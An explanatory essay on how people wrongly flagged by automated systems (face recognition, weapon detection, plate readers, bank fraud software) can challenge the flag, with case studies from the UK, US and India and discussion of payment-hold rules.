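A check can reach the right answer and still fail to protect the person flagged. On 20 October 2025, software scanning camera footage at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a possible gun. Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was holding a bag of crisps. Omnilert, which supplied the system, told reporters that its reviewers had verified the image and passed it to the school district's safety team within seconds. The safety team reviewed it, found no weapon and cancelled the alert. But the principal, reportedly unaware of the cancellation, contacted the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Officers arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed Allen.

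One set of reviewers missed the error and another caught it quickly. The principal had received the alert but, by this account, not the cancellation, and no one between her and the arriving officers asked whether the alert was still in effect.

The district could have kept the alert from the principal until its safety team had decided. But if a gun is real, even half a minute's delay might lead to deaths, which is a strong reason to tell everyone at once. A better arrangement would let the police set off immediately and have the dispatcher ring the safety team while the officers drive. That adds no delay if the gun is real, and the officers would have learned about the crisps before they reached the boy. It also requires one named person to make the call, because otherwise everyone can assume that somebody else will.

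London's system carries some of the same risk, because alerts appear on the handsets in the street and the screens in the van at the same time. An officer could set off before colleagues in the van have finished checking the match. The risk is smaller when the engagement officer who judges the match also approaches the person. In the Croydon trial, according to the Metropolitan Police, staff monitored the camera feeds remotely while other officers responded on the ground. This removes the need for a van, but adds a step, since remote staff who reject a match have to relay that decision to the officers on the ground.

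### Confirming a number plate

Number-plate readers compare passing vehicles with lists of stolen or wanted ones. American police departments commonly tell officers to confirm, before a stop, that the software read the plate correctly and that the vehicle is the one on the list. Officers have better evidence for this check than reviewers comparing two faces, who repeat the software's task with the same pictures. An officer behind a car can read the plate directly and compare the car's make and colour with a written description that the software may never have used.

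A well-known stop in San Francisco in 2009 went wrong because officers left out part of the check. An automatic license plate reader misread a 3 as a 7 on the plate of Denise Green's Lexus. The plate with the 7 belonged to a GMC truck. The officers in the camera car had a blurred picture and passed the alert on by radio. Department policy called for visual confirmation, but the sergeant who made the stop did not read the whole plate. Police held Green at gunpoint and handcuffed her. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a jury could find the stop unreasonable.

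In August 2020, officers in Aurora, Colorado, stopped Brittney Gilliam, who was driving a family car with four children in it, and made the children lie on the ground. The software had read the car's plate correctly, and the number matched a stolen vehicle, but that vehicle was a motorcycle registered in Montana. Officers could not have caught the mistake by confirming the plate alone, but they would have caught it by comparing the vehicle description with the car.

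Both checks take a few seconds, and the officer can usually do them while following the car, so they barely delay the stop. San Francisco's rule still failed because the sergeant relied on colleagues who had been unable to do the check. A rule making the officer who starts the stop responsible for reading the plate would have closed that gap, and Baltimore County's police could have benefited from a similar rule.

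### Police alerts from shops in four seconds

The British company Facewatch runs face recognition in more than 100 shops, including branches of Sainsbury's, B&M and Spar. Until now its system has scanned faces at the door and alerted shop staff when someone on its watchlist came in. Stan (2026), in *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged*, reported in July that the company planned to alert the police as well, starting in the autumn. Its chief executive, Nick Fisher, said the alert would take an average of four seconds when the system matched one of the "worst offenders".

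Those four seconds have to cover everything between the match and the warning. A reviewer already sitting at a screen could compare two faces in that time and reject an obvious mistake. Two reviewers would hardly have time to form separate opinions, and nobody could find out whether the shopper has a brother or whether the shop that reported her had accused the right person. If no one looks at the pictures before the warning goes out, the police receive an alert that may be much less reliable than one from their own cameras.

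Facewatch could do the slower checks before an entry goes live. "Worst offenders" should be a short list, so staff could spend an hour on each entry, checking the photograph, the evidence for the offence and when the entry should expire. This would deal with false records, which staff can't detect by comparing two faces at the last second. It wouldn't prevent false matches with lookalikes, because those happen only when a lookalike walks in.

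For those, the best time to check is probably the few minutes before a police car arrives. A trained member of staff could compare the pictures properly and look at the shopper from a distance, without speaking to her. If she isn't the person flagged, the police would need to hear that as quickly as they heard about the match. The College of Policing guidance requires trained police staff to review each alert, but it excludes systems run by private companies, so it does not settle who should do any of this.

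## What a person can do when stopped or told to leave

Once an officer or a guard approaches, the person they suspect can dispute the flag herself. The four conditions for a working challenge still apply, but staff may also ask her for papers or fingerprints, for example, and refusing can have consequences for her.

### Shaun Thompson at London Bridge

Thompson's stop in 2024 is unusually well documented because he went to court over it. On 23 February he was going home from a shift with Street Fathers, a volunteer group that works with young people at risk from gangs, when he passed police cameras near London Bridge station. Officers stopped him because the software matched him to his wanted brother, who Holgate and Farbey record was on bail on suspicion of causing Thompson grievous bodily harm.

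Thompson gave his own account in the BBC's *Facial recognition tech mistook me for wanted man*. Officers told him he was a wanted man. When he asked what for, they replied, "that's what we're here to find out". They asked for his fingerprints, but he refused. They let him go after about 30 minutes, once he had shown them a photograph of his passport.

Holgate and Farbey's version differs in places. They write that the officers doubted he was the man on the watchlist, which is hard to reconcile with their telling him flatly that he was wanted. They also write that the police threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints, which the BBC doesn't report. They don't say how long the stop lasted. They write that it ended because the passport photograph confirmed who he was and because the officers had looked up his brother on the Police National Computer, a shared database of police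 records.

Both versions could be true, because an officer can doubt a match and still speak as if it were certain, and Thompson may not have known what the officers were looking up. No court had to choose between the accounts. The force agreed in December 2024 to pay him a settlement over the stop, and the later judgment dealt only with the force's new policy.

Thompson might have cleared himself much sooner if he had known whom the police were looking for. Officers have reasons not to give the name, since a wanted man would deny that it was his, and a stranger has no right to know that someone else is on the list. But they could have asked whether he had a brother, which would have revealed almost nothing, and they would have known from his answer what to look up. Neither account mentions anyone asking him this.

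Thompson's refusal to give fingerprints was weak evidence of whether he was wanted. A wanted man has an obvious motive to refuse, but Thompson had a motive too. He told the court he worried that police would frighten innocent people into giving up data for a police database. If innocent and wanted people refuse about equally often, a refusal is no evidence either way. He still faced the threat of arrest for refusing.

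### How strong a rebuttal has to be

Officers who disbelieve a denial are not necessarily being unfair. If $p$ is the precision of the system and $e$ is whatever the person offers in reply, the odds that the alert is right become

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{P(e\mid\text{alert right})}{P(e\mid\text{alert wrong})}$$

If everyone who is wrongly flagged says the flag is wrong, and so do half of those who are correctly flagged, a denial halves the odds that the flag is correct. If half of the wrongly flagged people can produce a convincing document in another name, but only one in 1,000 of the correctly flagged can, producing one divides those odds by 500. These rates are invented, but the precision figures in the table come from the real deployments described earlier.

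| Where and when | Chance the alert is right | After a denial | After a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand supermarkets, 2024 | 69% | 53% | under 1% |
| London police, January to September 2024 | 97.9% | 96% | 9% |
| London police, year to September 2025 | 99.5% | 99% | 28% |

With better software, the police stop fewer innocent people, but the innocent people they do stop are harder to believe. In the period when officers stopped Thompson, a passport would have cut the chance that he was the wanted man to 9%. At today's precision, the same passport would leave it at 28%, and a cautious officer might well want more evidence. One more independent piece of evidence, even if only 20 times more likely to turn up when the alert is wrong than when it is right, would cut the chance to 2%. Officers therefore have good reason to check police records as well as the person's papers, as the officers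 at London Bridge did.

The calculation starts from the chance that an average alert is correct, so an officer who already doubts the match from the pictures should start from a much lower chance. A passport is also weaker evidence of a mistaken match in family cases, where the software is most likely to be wrong, because a wanted man is far more likely to have a picture of his brother's passport than of a stranger's.

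### Warren Rajah at Sainsbury's

Early in 2026, a security guard and two managers surrounded Warren Rajah while he was shopping at a Sainsbury's in south London, and one of the managers escorted him out in front of his neighbours. According to Paul, in *Sainsbury’s apologises after kicking innocent man out of supermarket*, staff told Rajah that the face recognition system had flagged him, but not what he was supposed to have done. The system had actually flagged another shopper, and staff had approached the wrong man.

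They pointed him to a sign and told him to email the supplier, Facewatch, which he had never heard of. Facewatch asked for a copy of his passport and a photograph, and then confirmed that he wasn't on its database and that none of its alerts had been about him.

Nothing Rajah was carrying could have cleared him. A driving licence would have proved that he was Warren Rajah, but not whether he was the person in the alert. The store's own device held a picture that would have cleared him, because it was taken shortly before and showed somebody else, probably wearing different clothes. A shopper in his position should ask the staff to look at that picture again while he stands in front of them. This takes a few seconds, and they needn't show him the picture, since that would expose the other shopper.

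The software's accuracy figures don't cover this mistake. After an alert, staff have to find the person the camera saw at the door among everyone in the aisles, without the software's help. If $p$ is the share of alerts that are correct and $q$ is the share of approaches in which staff reach the person in the picture, the share of approaches that reach someone on the watchlist is $p \times q$. Facewatch advertises an accuracy of 99.98%. Under the generous assumptions that this means only one alert in 5,000 is wrong and that staff pick out the right shopper 98% of the time, about one approach in 50 goes to the wrong person, which is a hundred times the software's assumed error rate.

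The 98% is a guess. A shop could replace it with a real figure by recording every approach and comparing the person staff spoke to with the picture in the alert. Without such a record, a shop can keep throwing out innocent people even while its supplier accurately reports that the system works very well. After the incident, Sainsbury's said the technology was not at fault, and Facewatch blamed human error in the store. Both were probably right, but Rajah had still had to contact Facewatch, which had made no mistake about him.

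Sainsbury's pauses the system after a complaint. This is sensible, because the same staff might otherwise repeat the mistake that afternoon, and it gives the store a reason to find out quickly what happened. But it doesn't help the shopper who complained, because he is already outside. He needed the managers to pause briefly before they took him to the door.

A shopper who does learn the accusation may still struggle to answer it. Staff at a Budgens told one woman to leave, saying she had stolen "loads of meat" the week before, according to TechRadar's *Shaking from head to toe* (October 2026). She and her husband hadn't been to that shop for months. She could deny it, and perhaps show a bank statement with no purchases there, but that wouldn't rule out theft. The shop that reported the theft should have had video of it, and someone could have compared it with her.

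### Evidence that Florida police left unexamined

Robert Dillon had eight months to rebut a face recognition match, and he had a lot to say against it. In November 2023, a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. A sergeant at the sheriff's office ran pictures of the suspect through face recognition and reported a "93% match" for Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. The fullest account is the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), which gives his side of a lawsuit against the police.

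The investigating officer rang Dillon that December and said he was convinced Dillon was the man he was looking for. Dillon replied that he had never been to the town, had a scar running from his hairline to his nose, and would cooperate. He then rang the officer's department to ask about the call, and the person who answered said it sounded like a scam. He heard nothing more until a deputy arrived to arrest him in August 2024.

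By then the officer had gathered further evidence in Dillon's favour. A search of number-plate readers found neither of his vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. That alone proves little, since he could have borrowed a car. But the manager of the McDonald's had described the suspect as a regular customer, which a man living 300 miles away was unlikely to be. The complaint alleges that the officer's application for an arrest warrant left out all of this evidence, along with Dillon's denial and his scar. If so, the judge who signed the warrant saw only the evidence against him.

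The application also included the manager's identification of Dillon from six photographs, but this was not independent of the software's match. The software had chosen Dillon because he resembled the man on the video, and the police had chosen the other five people because they resembled Dillon. An honest witness who remembered the real suspect would tend to pick Dillon for the same reason the software did. Action News Jax cites a police report that two witnesses identified him, while the complaint describes one. A second witness would have added little, because both would be responding to the same resemblance.

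When the deputy came to Dillon's door, Dillon's wife said that her husband had never even been up there. The deputy replied, "This isn't our investigation, it's all Jacksonville." He was the only official who met Dillon before the arrest. He had a signed warrant but no knowledge of the case. Prosecutors dropped the charges in October, about two months later.

Jalil Richardson's timesheets were even simpler evidence. Jacksonville police used face recognition to identify him as the man who sold a stolen car there in April 2025. The San Antonio Observer's *Florida Police Used AI to Jail A Black Man* reports that his lawyer later produced the timesheets, which showed that he had been at work in North Carolina. He spent a month in a North Carolina jail and 50 more days in Jacksonville while his lawyer tried to clear him, according to the Atlanta Black Star, and Gizmodo reports that he lost his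 job, car and home. An officer could have got the timesheets by phoning his employer before asking for a warrant.

In a third Jacksonville case, a deputy arrested and interrogated a father of two, whom reporters call Nick, on charges of soliciting a child online. According to *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026), he was innocent, and the deputy had relied on face recognition when she should have investigated.

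In both Dillon's and Richardson's cases, the time to challenge the flag was before the arrest, when an officer was writing to a judge. A rule could require the officer to include in the application what the suspect said when asked, and every search that failed to connect him to the crime. If nobody has asked the suspect anything, the officer should say so and explain why. Officers sometimes have a good reason not to call a suspect, because a call may prompt a guilty man to run or destroy evidence, but that reason no longer applies once an officer has called him.

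### When officers trust the match over the papers

The most serious claim of this kind concerns Mobile Fortify, a phone app carried by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers. It compares a person's face with photographs in government databases and returns a name and immigration details. In October 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that ICE treated an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an officer could ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app identified the person as an alien.

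This is an opponent's account of what officials told him. It is specific enough to take seriously, but it describes what officers may do, not how often they have rejected genuine documents.

There is some reason to doubt a birth certificate, because without a photograph it can't show that the person holding it is the person it names. A face match can't settle citizenship either, because the file it finds may be out of date. If a woman became a citizen last month and the app correctly matches her to a photograph from her old visa, her new citizenship certificate is better evidence of her status than the match. Treating the match as definitive confuses who she is with what she is entitled to.

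The match can also be wrong. In an Oregon court case, a federal official testified about officers who had used the app twice on a woman they had detained. It returned two different names, so at least one was wrong. A second scan is an easy test that anyone could ask for, but two scans that agree prove less than two that differ, because the software may make the same mistake twice.

An ordinary trespass case gives better evidence of an officer trusting a match over a good document. In September 2023 the Peppermill Casino in Reno, Nevada, called the police because its cameras had matched a customer to a man it had banned. The customer showed the police his Real ID, a licence that meets federal identity standards, but they believed the match, according to a lawyer's blog post, The Civil Rights Lawyer's *Wrong Woman Jailed 13 Days For Triple Fatal Crash*. By the customer's account, a fingerprint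 check at the jail identified him some hours later. An officer can look up a licence like that by radio. If the state's record shows the same name and face, forging a card could not have produced that record, and very few banned gamblers could get a false one entered.

### Making a correction last

Clearing up one stop doesn't prevent the next. In 2025, staff at a Home Bargains shop in Greater Manchester told Danielle Horan to leave without saying why, and staff at a second branch threw her out less than two weeks later. She eventually learned that she was on a Facewatch watchlist, accused of stealing about £10 worth of toilet rolls. Her bank records showed that she had paid for them. The cameras had recognised her correctly both times. If staff at the first shop had told her about the accusation, she could have disproved it before staff at the second acted on it.

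What has to change depends on what went wrong:

| What went wrong | What needs correcting | How the mistake could return |
|---|---|---|
| A watchlist entry accuses someone falsely (Horan) | The entry, in every shop that receives it | One shop keeps an old copy |
| The person looks like someone on the list (Thompson) | Nothing in the entry, which is accurate | He walks past another camera |
| Staff approach the wrong shopper (Rajah) | The store's procedure | The next alert on a busy day |
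| Police arrest the wrong person (Dillon) | Arrest records, photographs and all their copies | An employer or another officer searches his name or face |

British data protection law helps with the first row. A company that corrects or deletes someone's data must normally tell everyone it has shared the data with. London's police delete each watchlist within 24 hours, but they compile the next one from their underlying records, so a false entry can return unless somebody corrects those records.

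Air travellers whom a system confuses with someone else have a lasting remedy. A traveller whom US airport security keeps stopping can apply to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program with copies of her identity documents. She receives a redress control number, which she enters whenever she books a flight. The government checks it along with her name and date of birth before the airline issues a boarding pass, so it has her evidence before the flag can disrupt her trip. The department says almost none of the applicants are on the terrorist watchlist.

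The redress number helps less when someone really is on a list but shouldn't be. In 2004 an FBI agent put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the no-fly list by filling in a form wrongly. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport the following January. She applied for redress, but the reply didn't tell her whether she was on a list. The agent's mistake came out only in her lawsuit, nearly nine years after the arrest. Agencies had copied the error from one to another, so in 2014 a federal judge ordered the government to trace it through its databases and correct it in each.

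Arrest records spread in the same way. It took nearly a year to expunge Dillon's, according to the ACLU of Florida. His mugshot stayed on a county website until a television reporter intervened, and it remained on private sites after that. Payne (2026) reports in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* that a judge ordered Nick's case expunged, but a police report covered by the order survived. An expungement order needs to list everyone who holds a copy of the record and set a date by which each must confirm that it is gone.

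Dillon also risks being misidentified again, even if his arrest record is expunged. His complaint says his photographs are still in the databases that police search for matches. Such databases often include driving licence pictures, which are unrelated to the arrest. If a camera films someone who looks like him, the software may well return his name again, and an officer who finds no record of the first mistake will have no warning.

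Florida prosecutors keep a "Brady list" of police officers whose credibility as witnesses is in doubt. The deputy who arrested Nick is not on it, because the list is generally for dishonesty and similar offences, a spokesman told Webster-Bass. Leaving her off seems fair, since nobody suggests that she lied, but a defence lawyer in her next face recognition case may never hear about Nick's. A separate log of wrong matches, kept by case and open to defence lawyers, would let them find out about such errors without implying that an officer lied.

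### Giving up more data to prove innocence

Most of these remedies require the wrongly flagged person to hand over more personal data. Rajah had to send a passport copy and a photograph to a company he had never dealt with, and then learned that it held nothing about him. The document behind ICE's app reportedly says that people cannot decline a scan and that the government keeps the pictures for 15 years, even those of citizens. Such remedies are unlikely to satisfy someone who objects to face recognition because it collects too much data about innocent people.

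Facewatch needs a photograph to search its database for a face, and it asks for a passport so that people can't send in a neighbour's photograph to find out whether the neighbour is an accused thief. Those are good reasons when someone writes in to ask whether he is on the list. But Rajah should never have needed to ask, because the store could have seen from its own alert that it had the wrong man. An organisation should check all the evidence it already holds before it asks the person for any.

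With Thompson, the officers did need something from him or from their own records, since they couldn't be sure of telling two brothers apart by sight. He showed them a picture on his own phone and kept the phone, which was about the least he could have done to settle the question. Fingerprints would have been more decisive, because even identical twins have different ones, and they reportedly freed the man in Reno after his licence had failed to. Some people would sensibly prefer giving fingerprints to half an hour of questions if the police said beforehand that they would compare the prints with the wanted man's and delete them on the spot, and then did so, but the choice isn't free when the alternative is arrest.

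People also differ in what identification they can show. At the 2021 census, about one in seven residents of England and Wales had no passport, and many passport holders don't keep a photograph of theirs. If showing a passport becomes the normal way to clear a false alert, people with the fewest documents will be stopped the longest. Officers should therefore accept other evidence that is easy to check, such as a phone call to an employer.

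The conflict is sharpest for lasting corrections. Police could spare Thompson further stops by keeping his face on a list of people to ignore, much as a redress number spares a traveller. But they would then permanently hold the biometric data of a man suspected of nothing, which is what he feared when he refused to give his fingerprints. He might accept that if he walks past the cameras every day, and it should be his decision. Police could instead add a note to his brother's watchlist entry explaining that the wanted man has a brother who looks like him and how to tell them apart. This would need much less data, and an officer could read it before walking over.

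## Objecting to a blocked payment or frozen account

Police at London Bridge took half an hour to confirm Shaun Thompson's identity. A bank can usually confirm a customer's identity in under a minute, because it already has her phone number and has linked its app to her phone. Although few people would call it a challenge, confirming a blocked card payment is therefore probably the most common way to challenge a flag before it does harm.

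### "Was this you?"

Suppose a woman from Leeds tries to buy a £600 bicycle in Lisbon. She taps her card, and the shop's terminal sends a request to her bank. The bank's software compares the payment with her past spending and scores it in a fraction of a second. The score is above the threshold, so the bank declines the payment, and the terminal shows only that it has failed.

A few seconds later, the bank sends a message to her phone with the shop's name and the amount, asking whether she made the payment. She presses "yes". The bank may want more proof, such as her fingerprint in its app or a code it texts her. It then tells her to try again, because the shop has to send a new request to replace the one the bank refused. She taps her card, the software takes her answer into account, and the payment goes through. With online purchases, the bank can often ask for the extra proof before it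 replies to the shop, so she doesn't need to retry.

This exchange meets all four conditions for a working challenge. She knows about the flag, her answer is relevant to it, the software that receives the answer can release the payment, and she is still standing at the till. The bank needs no staff for this. If her phone has no signal or the bank has an old number for her, she has to ring the bank while the shop keeps the bicycle.

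Her answer is good evidence of who is paying, since someone who has stolen her card number doesn't normally have her phone. It is hardly any evidence of whether the seller is honest, because a customer whom a fraudster has deceived also wants the payment to go through. Some invented figures for 100 blocked payments show the difference:

| Who is paying | Blocked payments | Share who answer "yes" | Confirmed payments |
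|---|---|---|---|
| The customer, for something genuine | 70 | 95% | 66.5 |
| The customer, deceived by a fraudster | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
| A thief | 20 | 2% | 0.4 |

Thieves made 20% of the blocked payments but only 0.5% of those that customers confirmed. Scams made up 10% of the blocked payments and 12% of the confirmed ones. A bank that releases every confirmed payment therefore stops nearly all the card theft but hardly any of the scams.

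Fraudsters can also defeat the identity check by getting the customer to complete it for them. They often ring her, pretend to be the bank's fraud department, and ask her to read out the code that has just arrived. If the text shows the amount and the seller next to the code, she at least has a chance to notice that she is approving a payment.

### Customers coached to say yes

*Authorized Fraud Puts Bank Intervention to the Test* (PYMNTS, 2026) points out that the usual checks work properly in these scams. The customer has the right credentials, may visit the branch in person, and confirms the payment. The article describes a $390,000 lawsuit alleging that staff at PNC, an American bank, missed warning signs in two transactions on consecutive days. It also reports that 70% of the financial institutions surveyed use behavioural analytics, which compare a payment with the customer's past behaviour.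 Such software can flag a payment even when the real customer is making it, but staff then have to decide what to do if he insists.

Fraudsters prepare their victims for the bank's questions. A man who believes he is buying shares through a broker may have been told to say he is paying for building work. A customer who owes a real builder £4,000 will give the same answer. Asking either of them how sure he is won't help the bank tell them apart, and the victim may well be more insistent if the fraudster has told him that a delay will ruin the investment.

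The bank needs evidence that the fraudster can't supply. The payer's contract is good evidence that his builder exists, but not that the account number on the invoice is the builder's. Criminals who break into a firm's email sometimes send its customers real invoices with the account number changed. The payer could rule that out by ringing the builder on a number he had before the invoice arrived. Suppose 90% of genuine payers can get this confirmation, but only 2% of deceived ones can. Among the confirmed payments in the table, the share of scams would fall from 12% to about 0.3%.

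A relative or friend who has never spoken to the fraudster could also help. The Hindi newspaper Jagran reports a November 2026 proposal by the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, to let customers choose a trusted person who would approve electronic transfers within an hour. The customer would lose some privacy, and sometimes the relative is taking the money, so this should stay the customer's choice.

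A reasonable policy would release the money once the customer confirms the payment if the software flags a possible stolen card, but require outside evidence if it flags a possible scam. The main objection to requiring evidence is that the money is the customer's and she may be right about the person she is paying. English law gives this objection considerable support. In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), a customer whom criminals had tricked into sending £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates argued that her bank should have stopped her. The Supreme Court held that a bank's basic duty is to promptly carry out a payment its customer has authorised.

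When a British customer insists on paying a fraudster, the banks can now lose money too. *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (Evans and Patel, 2024) describes a scheme, begun in October 2024, that reimburses people tricked into making bank transfers. Victims can get their money back, up to a limit, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, and the paying and receiving banks split the cost.

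The scheme also gives banks a reason to hold too many payments. If the £4,000 transfer is a scam, the payer's bank could lose about £2,000. Suppose a hold costs £20 in staff time and always stops the scam. The bank then saves money by holding any such payment with more than a 1% chance of being a scam, even if that delays about 99 honest customers for every scam it stops.

### Up to four business days in Britain

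A British bank must normally get a payment into the recipient's account by the end of the next business day, according to the RPC, a committee that reviews the government's impact assessments. Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have let the payer's bank take until the end of the fourth business day if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The bank must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day and delay the payment no longer than necessary, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024).

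The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, interprets these rules in *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). Reasonable grounds need "an objective factual foundation" and more than speculation. An unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious and is at first only a reason to enquire further. The FCA expects banks to consider their software's output, but a score that mainly measures how unusual a payment is would probably not justify a hold by itself.

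The bank may use the extra time only to contact the payer or others who can help, such as the police or the recipient's bank. It must send the money as soon as it has established that it should. By the end of the next business day, it must tell the payer that the payment is delayed, why, and anything it needs from him. The FCA wants this notice to include the grounds for suspicion, unless the law forbids it. It also thinks banks will probably need staff whom customers can reach immediately, by phone or in a branch.

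These are good rules, but they might not save the payer's deal with his builder. If the bank receives his order on Friday, it has until the end of Monday to find grounds for a delay and tell him. It can then hold the payment until the end of Thursday, two days after the builder needed the money. The bank would owe him any interest or charges the delay caused, such as the builder's fee for late payment. The FCA says the bank doesn't have to cover wider losses, so if he lost this builder and the next one charged more, he would presumably bear the extra cost. The bank could reduce this risk by asking for his deadline in its first message and prioritising urgent payments.

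The power covers only sterling payments within the UK and excludes card payments initiated by the seller, so it wouldn't apply to the bicycle. The bank also can't use it when it suspects the payer himself. The bank can still refuse a payment altogether, but it must then give its reasons unless that would be unlawful, according to a policy note about the regulations on the website of the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

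Firms told the FCA that a payer who trusts the fraudster may simply send the money through another bank. Under the FCA's guidance, a bank may try to talk him out of it. EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time* describes the purpose of the delay as giving banks and police time to reach victims and "break the fraudster's spell". To do that, the bank has to give specific reasons for its concern, not just say that the payment is "under review". For example, if the bank can lawfully say that the recipient's account is three days old, a deceived customer has a reason to stop, and a customer paying a genuine builder knows to ask him whether he has just changed banks.

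### Holding a sum or a whole account in India

The British rules treat the customer as a possible victim, while India's new rules mainly concern customers who may be money mules, people who let stolen money pass through their accounts, knowingly or not. On 4 August 2026, India's Supreme Court ordered the Reserve Bank of India to write a standard procedure for temporary "debit holds", which stop money leaving an account.

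The RBI's September draft would have banks hold only the disputed sum and give customers 20 days to respond, as Free Press Journal's *Bank Account Flagged Over Cyber Fraud, Will All Your Money Be Frozen?* explains. It covered transactions of 1,000 rupees or more that monitoring software, including AI, had flagged. EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026) adds that the draft still allowed banks to hold whole accounts as a last resort.

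That draft is now out of date because the RBI issued final rules for six categories of banks on 27 November. The banks must follow them from 1 July 2027 and may start earlier. *RBI issues new norms for payment banks to tackle money mule accounts* (Webindia123, 2026) and *The Power to Freeze Money, and the Governance to Wield It* (Gupta, 2026) set out the new terms.

| | September draft | Final rules |
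|---|---|---|
| What the bank may hold | The disputed sum, or the whole account as a last resort | The sum or the account, with approval from a more senior level |
| Time for the customer to explain | 20 days | 7 days |
| Time for the bank to decide | 10 days | 7 days |
| Time for the police or another authority to order a longer hold | 30 days | 30 days |
| Total if every step takes its full time | 60 days | 44 days |

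The shorter time for the bank's decision is an improvement. Cutting the customer's time to reply from 20 days to seven doesn't help someone who replies on the first day, since they could already do that. It hurts a customer who is in hospital or waiting for a document, because the bank reports the case to the police if it hears nothing by the deadline.

The final rules may be worse than the draft for a customer who can't satisfy the bank. The draft limited a hold to 60 days unless an authority directed otherwise. Under the final rules, if no official order arrives within 30 days of the report to the police, the bank must lift the hold on the 31st day, "provided" it is satisfied with its own enhanced checks on the account. A bank that isn't satisfied could apparently keep the hold without an order.

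The final text also tells banks to avoid the "mechanical application of hold at account level". Suppose a shopkeeper has 200,000 rupees in his account, 5,000 of which came from a customer who paid with stolen money. If the bank holds only the disputed sum, he can still use 195,000 rupees for wages and stock, whereas holding the whole account blocks 40 times the amount in dispute.

But if he is really renting his account to a gang, the other 195,000 rupees may belong to victims who haven't complained yet, and the gang could withdraw it within minutes. A bank should therefore have evidence about who controls the account, not just about one payment, before it freezes everything. The RBI seems to take a similar view. Business Standard's *RBI allows banks to place debit holds on highly suspicious transactions* (2026) quotes its clarification that accounts with suspicious transactions "are not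 necessarily highly suspicious accounts".

Limiting a freeze to the disputed sum doesn't help if the customer needs to spend that money. *M/S S.S. Enterprises vs Uco Bank & Ors on 6 October, 2026* (Singh, 2026), a Delhi High Court decision, describes a firm that received 37 million rupees under a business agreement on 8 July and asked its bank to make a transfer. The bank didn't make the transfer and told the firm some identity formalities were pending. The firm completed a biometric identity check two days later. On 13 July the other company cancelled the deal because the transfer had not gone through, and asked for its money back.

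In court, the bank relied partly on an internal circular under which it blocks an account that exceeds a preset limit. The firm had spent its few days proving its identity, when the limit was at least part of the obstacle. The limit was a fixed rule, but the same problem could arise with an AI system. To protect its clients' confidentiality, the firm refused to answer the bank's questions about invoices and turnover, so the later delay was partly its own choice. Even the RBI's new timetable would not have guaranteed an answer before the deal collapsed, because it allows the bank seven days to consider an explanation and the firm had only five days in all.

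Gupta doubts that small co-operative banks can use this power fairly, because they can't run a fraud desk around the clock as a large bank can. Singapore gives the decision to the police, who see many scams. They can order banks to restrict the account of someone they believe a fraudster is deceiving, and the customer can appeal. This probably works better for a victim who won't listen to his bank than for thousands of small disputed payments, each of which would need a police officer's attention.

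### When a bank may not give its reasons

A British bank that handles money it suspects is criminal can commit an offence under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002. It can protect itself by reporting its suspicion to the National Crime Agency and asking for consent to go ahead. The agency has seven working days to reply. If it refuses, the bank must normally wait another 31 days, and a court can extend that. Telling the customer about the report can be a separate crime, known as tipping off, if it is likely to damage an investigation. American law also forbids banks from telling customers that they have reported a transaction as suspicious.

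There is good reason for this secrecy, since a launderer who learns of a report can empty his accounts at other banks and destroy his records. But it also means an innocent customer whose payment is blocked gets a vague reply or none, and can only guess which transactions to explain.

He can still send evidence without waiting for a request. If a large sum has just arrived from a house sale, he can give the bank the solicitor's statement and ask it to pass this to whoever is reviewing the account. He can also ask for access to any money that isn't under suspicion. Since Parliament changed the law in 2023, British banks can in some circumstances let a customer use an account if they hold back at least the value of the suspected funds. And he can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can look at a bank's evidence in confidence, though it may be unable to tell him what it saw.

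A court can make a bank justify delaying a payment, but this can take years. HSBC delayed several payments by a customer, Jayesh Shah, in 2006 and 2007 because it suspected money laundering, and he claimed that the delays had cost him more than $300 million. In 2010 the Court of Appeal held that the bank could have to prove at trial that it had actually suspected money laundering. In 2012 the trial judge found that it had, and ruled against Shah.

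Banks can get some of the evidence they need without revealing a suspicion. If a bank asks every customer who receives more than £50,000 where the money came from, no customer can infer from the question that the bank suspects him. An honest customer can then supply the document that clears him before anyone has to decide whether to file a report.

Secrecy is also harder to defend as time passes. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reports that Kyle Horn, a precious-metals dealer in San Diego, says Bank of America suddenly closed his business's account with about $50,000 in it and has kept the money frozen for 18 months. He says this almost ruined his business, and he is suing to recover the money and to win protections for other customers. His allegations don't establish that an automated flag or a money-laundering report caused the freeze. But if a secrecy rule was behind such a long freeze,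 it would protect very little, since any criminal would have realised long before then that something was wrong. Lawmakers could reasonably require a bank to give its reasons after a few months unless a judge agrees that they should stay secret.

### How many holds are mistakes

The FCA's guidance gives no figure for the share of delayed payments that banks later release. The FCA asks banks to record the grounds for each delay, how long it lasted, and whether they completed or refused the payment. It said it would collect some of this data before proposing a permanent monitoring system. Some firms had asked it to count correct and mistaken delays separately. Indian banks don't have to follow the RBI's final rules until July 2027, so there is little to measure in India yet.

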